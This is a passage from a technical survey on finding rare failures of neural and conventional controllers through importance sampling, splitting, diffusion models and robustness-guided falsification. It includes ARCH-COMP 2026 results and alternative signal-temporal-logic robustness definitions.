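*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to neural networks that drive on a simulated motorway. Five other cars followed policies trained to imitate real drivers, and the random inputs had about 500 dimensions. Each run's score was its shortest time to collision. Sampling from the learned distributions produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

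The saving was smaller once the runs used for learning were counted. For one controller, 100,000 reweighted runs gave a probability of 20 in a million for the rarest event, with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for the same number of plain runs. But learning had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. For a second controller, which used camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs. The reweighted estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds, and at one they were less than half as large (190 against 432 in a million, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors). The four comparisons share the same runs, so they are not independent evidence of an underestimate.

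Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced hard levels with a series of distributions that gradually favour low-scoring runs. Their method changes a run's random inputs in the direction that lowers the score, and a neural network reshapes neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more. They compared it with plain sampling and with a form of splitting that also alters random inputs instead of restarting from saved states. Each method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. The last three columns give the typical relative error over ten trials, which for the racing controllers includes only the spread of the estimates:

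| System | Failures per million runs | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing controller 1 | 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing controller 2 | 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing controllers had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the first failed catastrophically more than twice as often. In the hill-climbing task, a formal proof covered the neural controller when the car started from rest, but failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed. Splitting did worse than plain sampling there because the failures occupy a thin, irregular region that is hard to explore in small steps. In a synthetic test, the advanced methods beat plain sampling only when the failure probability was below about one in 1,000.

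Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, used STL scores directly. Their simulated car changes lanes using a neural network that detects other vehicles by laser, and a statistical model reproduces the detector's errors. All four traffic rules they tested are "always" formulas whose inner temporal operators refer only to the past, so the score so far can never rise. They estimated how often the car breaks each rule and checked the answers against 100,000 plain runs:

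| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 0.0000071 | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic in the left lane | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

Splitting came close to the reference values on the first three rules, but violations of these rules are not very rare. On the fourth, its average estimate was seven times the reference value, though that value is based on only about five violations. Plain sampling was also allowed less simulation. Splitting started with 250 runs and replaced 25 at each stage, for a total of roughly 1,700 full or partial runs on the braking rule. The results also depended on how many runs the program discarded at each stage. For the rarest rule,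 a poor choice often left every run with the same score, so there was no basis for choosing which ones to copy.

### Generative models of failures

The cross-entropy method often uses simple distributions, such as bell curves, which fit badly when a system fails in several ways. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. The model learns to generate disturbances that lead to a requested score, and each round trains it on runs closer to failure.

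In one test, a simulated lunar lander missed its pad with probability 5.6 in 10 million. Estimating that probability by plain sampling took 2 billion runs and 520 days on a single processor core. When limited to 100,000 runs, the diffusion model eventually generated runs that failed 67% of the time, while the cross-entropy method found no failures.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry. In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the lorry, and noise distorts where the lorry perceives the car to be. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs, four of which braking could not physically have prevented. A search based on reinforcement learning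 caused collisions in 95% of its runs, but they all followed a similar and much less likely pattern.

Neither paper estimates a failure probability from the failures it generates. That would require weighting each run, and calculating the weight requires the run's likelihood under the diffusion model. For the lorry, the 2,000 runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that collisions happen on fewer than 0.15% of runs. That figure applies to a pessimistic noise model, which Warner and colleagues chose as the largest error a sensor may have.

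### Precise estimates that are far too low

All these methods rely on the score falling as a run approaches failure. Suppose the cruise controller can crash in two ways. In one run in 10 million, the gap shrinks gradually until the cars touch. In one run in a million, the gap is a comfortable 30 m until a lorry swerves into it and the car crashes at once. The true failure probability is therefore 1.1 in a million.

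With 1,000 runs per level, splitting follows the gradual route through seven levels, each passed with probability 0.1. It gives an estimate of 0.1 in a million, with a standard error of about 25%, which is 11 times too low. The estimate includes lorry crashes only if one appears among the first 1,000 runs, which has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. When one does appear, it passes every level and raises the estimate to about one in 1,000. The method is therefore correct on average, but almost every estimate is far too low. Ten repetitions would probably give similar wrong answers.

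In importance sampling, the learned distribution can concentrate on failures that contribute little to the total failure probability. When Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a distribution on the traffic-flow rule, it produced more violations from round to round while the estimated probability fell. The distribution had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely violations, and their importance weights were so small that they added up to almost nothing.

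One way to check a method is to try it where the answer is known. Jegourel and colleagues tested splitting on a model of failing and self-repairing components that was small enough for exact calculation. The average estimate was 1.34 in 10 million, and the true value was 1.18 in 10 million. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling for language models on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities had been estimated independently. For a driving system, an engineer can compare the method with plain sampling at a milder threshold, such as a gap below 9 m. This comparison does not test how well the method handles failures that skip the milder stages.

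Delecki and colleagues measure coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby. On a simulated F-16 that must avoid the ground, coverage was 98% for the diffusion model and 34% for the cross-entropy method. Low coverage shows that a method missed some types of failure, but measuring it requires a set of true failures. They drew 1,000 for each system by plain sampling, which is impractical for the systems that most need the check.

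Another safeguard is to keep drawing some runs from the original distribution, so that no situation becomes impossible to sample. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such a mixture for a walking robot that fails on about one run in 2,800. If a tenth of all runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and a failure that the learned part misses still appears at a tenth of its natural rate. For the lorry crash, that is once in 10 million runs. The limit of 10 holds only if the program chooses between the two distributions once per run. If it chooses again at every step, the limits for each step multiply together.

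Limiting the weights also makes a guaranteed error bound possible. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives one from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed spread of the weighted results and their largest possible value. In a standard version of this inequality, with weights of up to 10 and 10,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is at least about 0.9%, even if no run fails. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs and no failures gives a limit of 0.03%.

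## How does falsification use scores to find failures of neural controllers?

An engineer who wants to repair a controller needs an example of a failure more than an estimate of how often failures happen. Falsification is the search for such an example. A program looks for an initial state, an input or a disturbance that makes the system violate its property, usually by minimising the robustness score:

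$$\min_{x_0,\,u,\,w}\; \rho\big(\varphi,\; M(x_0,u,w)\big)$$

Here M is the simulator, which turns an initial state $x_0$, an input signal u and a disturbance w into a trace, and ρ is the score of the property φ on that trace. For the cruise controller, $x_0$ could be the starting gap and speeds, u the acceleration and braking of the car in front, and w the sensor noise. The search can stop at the first trace with a negative score, because that trace is a counterexample even if its score isn't the true minimum.

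Since the program chose $x_0$, $u$ and $w$, the engineer can replay the failing run exactly, then use the same values after a repair to check whether the failure is gone. But the search doesn't account for how likely an input is. It treats a driver who brakes hard three times in eight seconds the same as one who holds a steady speed, so the engineer has to restrict the search to inputs that could really occur, usually by setting a range for each.

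### The search loop

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, describe the basic loop behind most falsification tools. With the input written as a short list of numbers, it runs as follows:

1. An optimiser proposes a list of numbers, and the program turns it into an input signal.
2. The simulator runs the closed loop, in which the controller and the physical system react to each other.
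3. A monitor computes the robustness score of the trace.
4. If the score is negative, the program returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise the optimiser uses the scores so far to propose a new list.
5. The loop repeats until a failure turns up or the budget of simulations runs out.

The optimiser chooses a list of numbers because a signal has a value at every moment, and no optimiser can choose infinitely many values. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle at evenly spaced moments, three set the brake, and smooth curves join them. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the run scores about 0.4. With full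 throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2, and the run scores about −0.2.

A yes-or-no verdict would be "true" both for the run that reached 119.6 and for a run in which the car never moved. The optimiser could not rank these runs, so it could only search at random until it found a failure. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each in the yearly falsification competition never broke this speed limit, although holding down the accelerator is enough to exceed it.

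The way numbers encode the input signal can matter as much as the optimiser. Another requirement for the same car is that it stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the competition category that leaves the input format open, random search found a violation in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. In the category that fixes the format, where inputs stay constant and may jump every five seconds, it found one in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations on average. Too few numbers or too smooth a curve can make the failing input impossible to express, but each extra number enlarges the space to search.

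### Tools and optimisers

Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proposed this use of the robustness score in 2010. They searched the possible inputs with a random walk that favoured lower scores. Two MATLAB toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), made the method widely available. Five of the eight tools in the 2026 competition still derive from one of these toolboxes or use one to compute scores.

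Most tools use optimisers that need only scores, not derivatives, because the minimum and maximum in the score's definition give it kinks and the simulator may be a black box. Simulated annealing tries a random change to the current input. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search. A rise of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at T = 1 but only 0.7% at T = 0.1. The search can therefore escape a shallow local minimum early on, and later tends to stay near the minimum it has found.

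CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores, and moves and reshapes the distribution to fit them. This resembles the cross-entropy method for rare events, but it omits the likelihood ratios because falsification does not involve estimating a probability.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the inputs tested so far. The model predicts the score of an untested input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The optimiser next tries an input whose score is likely to be low or is still very uncertain. This makes good use of simulations that take a lot of computation, but Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) point out in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that the method scales poorly as the number of input parameters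 grows.

All of these methods can get stuck searching around one promising input. Zhang, Hasuo and colleagues (2018) addressed this with two layers of search. The upper layer uses Monte Carlo tree search to pick a coarse input range for each successive time interval, dividing its effort between ranges that have given low scores and ranges it has hardly tried. The lower layer uses an ordinary optimiser to look for the lowest score within the chosen ranges.

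Other tools reduce the number of simulations by learning a fast approximate model of the system, called a surrogate. ARIsTEO, one of the competition tools, fits a surrogate to a few runs of the original simulator and searches the surrogate for failures. It then tries each failure on the original simulator. If the failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data to improve the surrogate.

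Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model. Its prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, the last ten candidates with their scores, and the moment in each run that determined the score. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per search, this method beat the best 2025 competition tool on most of the 21 requirements tested, and on six it found a failure in the first simulation of every attempt. Knowledge of what the names mean explains much of this result. On the speed limit of 120, a smaller model given only numbered inputs and scores needed 25 simulations on average and found no failure in one of ten attempts. When the prompt also included the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the average fell to 1.4 simulations.

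### What changes with a neural controller

Engineers can often read a conventional controller's rules, such as the gap at which it switches to emergency braking, and test them one by one, but they can't read such rules from a neural network's weights. A small change in an observation can also change the network's command sharply, so failures may lie in narrow pockets of the input space. An optimiser can miss such a pocket because the score may not drop near it. If the network also interprets camera images, the input includes every pixel, which is far too many numbers for any of the optimisers above.

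Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia proposed compositional falsification for this last problem in 2017. Their example is an automatic emergency brake that relies on a network to recognise obstacles in images. They first leave out the network and run an ordinary falsifier on two versions of the car, one whose recognition is always right and one whose recognition is always wrong. If the car is safe even when recognition is always wrong, the images don't matter in that situation. If it crashes even with perfect recognition, the fault lies elsewhere. In the remaining situations, the outcome depends on the network. A second program searches only these for images that the network misreads, varying a few features such as the brightness and the position of the car ahead. The falsifier then checks whether the misreading causes a violation, since a car can stay safe despite a mistake that lasts for one frame.

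Song and colleagues carried out a broad comparison of neural and conventional controllers. They took nine industrial models, including a cruise controller, a fuel controller and a wind turbine, and trained neural controllers for them by reinforcement learning. They then tried to violate each model's main safety requirement with four optimisers, two from Breach and two from S-TaLiRo. Each optimiser made 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations. For the cruise controllers, which had to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and the fuel controllers, which had to keep the air-to-fuel ratio near its target, this many of the 30 attempts succeeded:

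| Controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise, neural (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise, neural (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise, neural (SAC) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel, neural (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, neural (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
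| Fuel, neural (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The abbreviations in brackets after "neural" are the training algorithms. Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of candidates downhill, and SOAR restarts its search adaptively.

One search can miss failures that another finds quickly. On the fuel controller trained with PPO, Nelder–Mead found a failure in every attempt, after about seven simulations on average. The two S-TaLiRo optimisers found none in 60 attempts, which took some 18,000 simulations in all. The choice of optimiser may not fully explain the difference, because results for the fuel controllers divide neatly by toolbox, and each toolbox adds its own techniques to the basic loop.

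Across all nine models, no optimiser found a failure in 12 of the 23 neural controllers, compared with one of the nine conventional ones. Song and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not effective enough for neural controllers. On their project page, *RQ2*, they suggest that neural controllers give the search more local minima and more points where the score has no derivative. But some of the 12 may satisfy the requirement, so the number of successful searches does not show whether a controller is good or the search is weak. For the steam condenser, no search found a failure in any of the three neural controllers. The conventional one failed at the first simulation, and random tests had already shown that its pressure overshot.

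### Using the network's activations

If the score alone gives too little guidance, a falsification program can also examine the activity of the network's neurons. In *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues borrowed coverage from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. They defined eight measures of how much of a network's behaviour the runs so far have exercised. Some record which neurons were strongly active at some moment, others record which neurons stayed active for a given time, and others record which neurons' outputs rose or fell during an interval.

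The search uses these measures in two loops. The inner loop minimises the robustness score around a chosen input, as usual. If it finds no failure, the search queues the inputs that made the network do something new, and the outer loop picks the next starting point from that queue. The search therefore returns to inputs that caused unusual behaviour, even if their scores aren't especially low.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 18 networks in three systems (a cruise controller, a fuel controller and a power converter) with six requirements. It clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo. Overall, the activation measures also guided the search better than a version that tracked coverage of the input space and ignored the network. They didn't do so in every case, so some of the gain over the older tools probably came from spreading the search more widely.

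Large networks also slow the search, which may run the network many thousands of times. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs* (2024) replaces the network during the search with a short program made of simple linear controllers that imitates it. On eight systems, this method's success rate was on average 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, and it found a violation 12.8 times as fast. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) treats the search as a motion-planning problem and saves time by extending an existing partial simulation at each step, instead of starting a new run as the basic loop does. It outperformed the alternatives on a car whose neural controller has to avoid obstacles.

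### Optimal control on a learned model

Kötz and colleagues go further than other surrogate methods, because their falsifier learns equations for the system's motion and calculates an input that should make the system fail. Their test system is a magnet that floats above a coil. A neural controller sets the current in the coil to hold the magnet at a reference position, and the falsifier chooses how that position moves within the range 1 to 3.

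The first experiment uses a random reference signal that jumps between its two limits. The program then trains a neural ODE, which is a differential equation with a neural network inside it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(x,u,t) + f_\theta(x,u,t)$$

The first term contains any physics the engineer already knows, and the network $f_\theta$ learns the rest from the recorded runs. Kötz and colleagues set the first term to zero for a fair comparison with other tools. The network has two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons, and they retrain it from scratch after each new run.

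The next step is to turn the network into an ordinary formula. A genetic algorithm combines the variables with arithmetic, sines, cosines and exponentials, and keeps the formula whose simulated trajectory best matches the recorded ones. This loses some accuracy, but the formula has exact derivatives, which let a solver work out how each part of the input affects the score. The score must also be smooth for this, so the program replaces each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation.

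The solver treats the reference position at every time step as a separate unknown, along with the state of the magnet at that step. It looks for the values that minimise the score, subject to the condition that each state follows from the one before:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{h}{2}\big(f_k + f_{k+1}\big)$$

Here h is the step length, 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, and $f_k$ is the learned rate of change at step k. Finally, the program runs the resulting input on the real simulator and computes the ordinary score. If the run fails, the search ends. If not, the program adds the run to the training data, which makes the surrogate more accurate in the region where it was wrong. In one successful case, the predicted score was −2.13 and the actual score was −2.01.

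The main requirement says that whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it must come within tolerance inside two seconds and stay there for a full second. A second version has a looser tolerance, so it is harder to violate. A third describes the magnet's movement in the first three seconds, with the reference confined to between 1.95 and 2.05. Kötz and colleagues allowed ten experiments per search and repeated each search ten times. They compared the results with those of the 2024 competition, where FReaK was the only tool that violated all three requirements in every attempt. FReaK also learns a surrogate, but a linear one in transformed variables. The table gives the number of successful searches and the average number of simulations they took:

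| Requirement | Kötz and colleagues | FReaK, open input format | FReaK, fixed input format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tolerance | 10 of 10, 3.0 | 10 of 10, 2.0 | 10 of 10, 37.2 |
| Looser tolerance | 10 of 10, 2.4 | 10 of 10, 30.9 | 10 of 10, 534 |
| First three seconds | 6 of 10, 4.8 | 10 of 10, 192 | 10 of 10, 165 |

These are very small numbers of simulations, and the results could have been even better. When the solver stopped without converging but its input still made the real system fail, Kötz and colleagues did not count the failure, although it would have been useful to an engineer.

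The comparison is uneven, though, because Kötz and colleagues let the reference change at every time step. The competition rules require it to stay constant for at least three seconds between jumps in the open format, and allow only three constant segments in the fixed one. For the first two requirements, their counterexamples move the reference so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle. Perhaps no controller could follow such a signal, in which case the failure reveals little about the network. The result shows that a good surrogate can find a failing input in a handful of runs when the input has many free values, but it does not show that the method would beat FReaK under the competition's rules.

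### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems with both digital and physical parts, has had a falsification category since 2017. Eight tools took part in the 2026 edition, and each had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams ran the tools on their own computers and submitted their counterexamples, which Khandait and colleagues replayed where their checking program supported the model. The systems tested included a car's transmission, an engine, a pacemaker, a line of five cars and an F-16 that has to avoid the ground.

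Two of the models have neural controllers. One is the floating magnet, for which these are the results with the fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and the average number of simulations they took:

| Tool | Search method | Standard tolerance | Looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | uniform sampling | 10, 277 | 4, 358 |
| ARIsTEO | surrogate model | 10, 129 | 1, 305 |
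| ATheNA | annealing with hand-written hints | 10, 53 | no result |
| ForeSee | tree search with CMA-ES | 10, 127 | 5, 809 |
| GLLMPro | language model | 10, 158 | 10, 170 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10, 76 | 0 |

On the standard tolerance, every tool was faster than random search, by a factor of about two to five. ATheNA was the fastest, but its team had studied each model and written an extra score by hand. For the magnet, this extra score rewards a low reference position at 20 seconds and makes up 80% of the total, and the robustness score makes up the rest. The checking program also did not confirm the magnet results of ATheNA and ARIsTEO.

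With the looser tolerance, random search did better than two of the tools that follow a score. The comparison puts Ψ-TaLiRo at a disadvantage because it had to divide 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. GLLMPro, a new tool built on OpenAI's GPT-5, was the only one to succeed every time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own language-model method did much worse on the magnet. It violated the standard requirement once in ten attempts and never violated the looser one. They used a smaller model, a different input format and at most 100 simulations. They report that their method works best when signal names suggest what causes what, and "reference position" suggests much less than "throttle".

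The other new method, CRLFal, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the input step by step. The agent's reward comes from a causation monitor like the one Zhang, An and colleagues developed, so the agent learns during a run which inputs bring a violation closer. On the hardest requirement for the line of cars, CRLFal succeeded in eight of ten attempts after about 44 simulations on average. ForeSee also succeeded eight times but needed about 523. CRLFal has no results for the magnet.

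Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. They also let teams submit partial results, since some tools don't support every requirement and some need slow tuning for each experiment.

### When the search finds nothing

The second neural controller in the competition is a recurrent network, which has an internal memory. It regulates the pressure in a steam condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. In 2025, FReaK found a violation of this requirement in all ten of its attempts, after 45 simulations on average, according to results listed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool that did found a violation, so an engineer who saw only that year's results might wrongly conclude that the controller was safe.

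An unsuccessful search therefore shows only that one optimiser, with one input format and one simulation budget, found no failure. It doesn't put a bound on how common failures are, because each input the optimiser tries depends on the earlier scores. If the scores lead it into a safe region of the input space, a thousand more simulations there provide no evidence about the rest of the space.

Random search is weaker at finding failures, but its samples are independent, so they give an upper bound on how common failures are. On the steam condenser, it found no failures in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. With 95% confidence, failures therefore make up less than 0.02% of the inputs it was drawing from. FReaK's success is compatible with this bound, since a good optimiser can find a region that random sampling would almost never hit.

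A successful search doesn't give a failure probability either. Suppose one input in a thousand makes the cruise controller fail. An optimiser that finds one such input and keeps searching nearby might produce 400 failures in its next 500 runs. That 80% failure rate reflects where the optimiser searched. Importance sampling can correct for this concentration, but most optimisers don't supply the probabilities it needs. Similarly, a success rate of ten out of ten in the competition means that the tool reliably finds a failure, not that the system usually fails.

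Part-X, a second optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed to combine a search with a statistical guarantee. It divides the input space into regions and fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each. It classifies a region when the fitted model predicts with high confidence that all scores there are positive or all are negative. It splits the undecided regions further and runs more of its simulations there. Finally, it uses the fitted models to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of the input space that violates the requirement. This share equals the failure probability only if every input is equally likely in practice.

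The intervals are only as accurate as the fitted models, and several in the 2026 results look wrong. For the hardest line-of-cars requirement, Part-X found no failures and gave an interval from zero to zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures in eight of ten attempts. Those failures could still be rare enough for their probability to round to zero. In the fixed format, Part-X gave the same interval for the rule that the car must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, even though it had found failures itself. Rounding can't explain that result, because random search needed only 74 simulations on average to find a failure, so roughly 1.3% of inputs must fail.

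Part-X's estimates can also be too high. Another requirement limits the car's speed in the first eight seconds if the engine turns slowly throughout the run. Part-X put the failing share at between 3.4% and 19.7%. At that rate, random search should need at most about 29 simulations on average, but it needed 472, which suggests a share of about 0.2%. Unless Part-X and the random search drew on different sets of inputs, both intervals are far off. Khandait and colleagues report the intervals without analysing them. An engineer who needs a guarantee after a search can get a more dependable one by drawing new, independent runs and counting the failures.

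## When does the score mislead, and what do other definitions repair?

The sign of a robustness score gives the verdict, and its size gives a distance within which every other trace gets the same verdict. Engineers also use the score to steer a search, train a controller or compare two runs, but the theorems don't cover how well it works for these purposes. Most proposed alternatives work better for one of them but lose part of the original guarantee.

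### Masking

Run A of the cruise controller scores 0.5, the margin of its recovery at 4 s, while φ₁ (keep at least 5 m) scores 2. If the car had come 1.4 m closer to the one in front at 3 s, leaving a gap of 5.6 m instead of 7 m, φ₁ would score only 0.6, but the whole run would still score 0.5.

*An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in teams of robots. If nine robots score 10 and one scores −0.01, the team scores −0.01. If every drone needs three neighbours that meet some condition, a drone with exactly three can score the same as a drone with five, because the third-best neighbour's margin determines both scores.

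Masking follows from the distance guarantee. Run A fails if one reading changes by slightly more than 0.5 m, however large the other margins are, so a definition that raises its score for those margins no longer measures a safe distance. An engineer who wants a guarantee about one trace should keep the minimum, and can log the scores of φ₁ and φ₂ separately to see what the minimum leaves out. There is more reason to use a different score for optimisation, because under the minimum, changes to any reading except the weakest seem to make no difference.

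### Scale

The minimum and maximum compare numbers without regard to their units. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm the first number is 1,000, which is larger than speed − 20 at any speed the car can reach, so changing the speed doesn't change the score. If the engine were measured in revolutions per hour, the constant would be 240,000, and the score would give the search information about the car's speed even less often.

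The obvious repair is to divide each margin by the range of its signal. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) considers a robot whose position ranges from 0 to 10 and whose battery ranges from 0 to 100. The position must exceed 5 while the battery stays above 30. At position 6, the raw score is 1 for any battery level of 31 or more. After division by the ranges, the position's margin is 0.1, and the battery's margin is smaller, and so sets the score, whenever the battery is below 40. The distance guarantee still holds if distances in each signal are also divided by its range.

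Normalisation makes margins comparable, but it does not tell a search which part of the formula can fail. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a car that must stay below a speed of 134 and below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. They multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors and made 30 attempts to find a violation with each. The table gives the number of successful attempts for Breach, which minimises the ordinary score, and for their own method:

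| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 |

Multiplying the car's speed by 10 gives the two quantities similar sizes, and Breach then failed every time. Zhang and colleagues examined its search on a nearly identical requirement and found that it was directed at exceeding the engine-speed limit, which this car cannot do. Dividing the car's speed by 100 worked best because the speed margin was then nearly always smaller, so the search focused on the part of the requirement that could fail.

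### Choosing which part to pursue

Their own method never compares the two margins. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For a requirement of the form "always (φ₁ and φ₂)", breaking either part is enough, so each part is a machine. In each round, the program picks one part and tries to lower only that part's score. The reward is what they call the hill-climbing gain:

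$$R = \frac{\text{highest score so far} - \text{latest score}}{\text{highest score so far}}$$

Suppose the search has cut the speed margin from 40 to 10 and the engine margin from 400 to 380. The gain R is the fraction by which a margin has fallen, so it is 0.75 for speed and 0.05 for the engine, regardless of units. The program picks the part with the largest value of $R + c\sqrt{2\ln(k-1)/N}$, where k is the number of the current round, N is how often it has tried that part, and c is a constant. The second term makes the program occasionally return to a part it has rarely tried.

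An "or" is harder to falsify because both parts must be false at the same moment. The program then scores one part only at moments when the other is already false. This works if each part is fairly easy to falsify separately. Otherwise there may be no such moments, and the search has no score to guide it.

The method also helped on requirements in their original units. For the two-limit requirement, with speed limits from 130 to 137, the average number of successes in 30 attempts rose from 14.1 to 28.2. For a floating magnet with a neural controller, the average rose less, from 20.8 to 22.6 on one requirement and from 27.2 to 30 on another. The published version handles only formulas with two parts.

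ForeSee, one of the tools in the 2026 falsification competition, extends the idea to formulas with more parts. It uses a score called QB-robustness, which follows one path down the formula's parse tree to a single predicate. ForeSee computes a number for the parts on that path and only a true-or-false verdict for the rest. At an "and", the value is the chosen part's score if all the other parts hold, and minus infinity if any of them fails. At an "or", the value is plus infinity if any other part is true. ForeSee uses a tree search to find which path gives the best progress.

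ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements, with 30 attempts at each, and ForeSee found violations more often on 25 of them. On several, Breach succeeded in at most two attempts and ForeSee in at least 29. ForeSee did much worse on a requirement that fails only if several parts, each hard to violate, fail together, because no single path guided the search well.

The sign of QB-robustness always matches the verdict, but its size no longer shows how much a run can change before the verdict does. For run A, the path through φ₁ gives a value of 2, although a change of just over 0.5 m can violate the property. Bandit rewards and QB-robustness are useful for finding failures, and an engineer who then wants a margin can compute the ordinary score of the failing run.

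### Blindness to time

If the gap in run A had been 12.5 m at 3 s as well as at 4 s, the car would have recovered a second before the deadline, but the score would still be 0.5. If the gap had instead reached 14 m at 4 s, the score would rise to 1, although the car would still have recovered at the last permitted reading.

Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with four signals that should become positive within a time window. The first is positive for much of the window, the second has one short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same peak and therefore the same score. The fourth is the third signal delayed slightly, and it violates the formula.

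Their time robustness measures how far events can move in time. For a predicate p at time t, the backward version is

$$\theta^-(p,t) = \pm\max\{d \ge 0 : p \text{ has the same truth value from } t-d \text{ to } t\},$$

with a plus sign if p is true at t and a minus sign if it is false. The forward version, θ⁺, looks from t to t + d instead. The usual minimum, maximum and sign-change rules then give a value for the whole formula. If θ⁻ has size s, every event can happen later by less than s without changing the verdict. For θ⁺, every event can happen earlier by less than s.

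Part of the recovery rule requires a gap of at least 12 m within 2 seconds of the alarm at 2 s. If we count only the readings, θ⁻ for this part is 0 in run A, because the gap first reaches 12 m at the 4 s deadline. In the version that recovers at 3 s, θ⁻ is 1 second.

Time robustness does not measure distance, so a recovery to 12.01 m counts as much as one to 30 m. It also jumps whenever a predicate changes its truth value, which makes it hard to optimise. Donzé and Maler therefore define a combined measure, which tightens every predicate from f ≥ 0 to f ≥ c for a chosen margin c and takes the time robustness of the result. For the early recovery, θ⁻ is 1 second for every margin up to 0.5 m and negative for larger ones. The resulting curve shows how much time a run can spare at each margin, but a search needs a single number to minimise.

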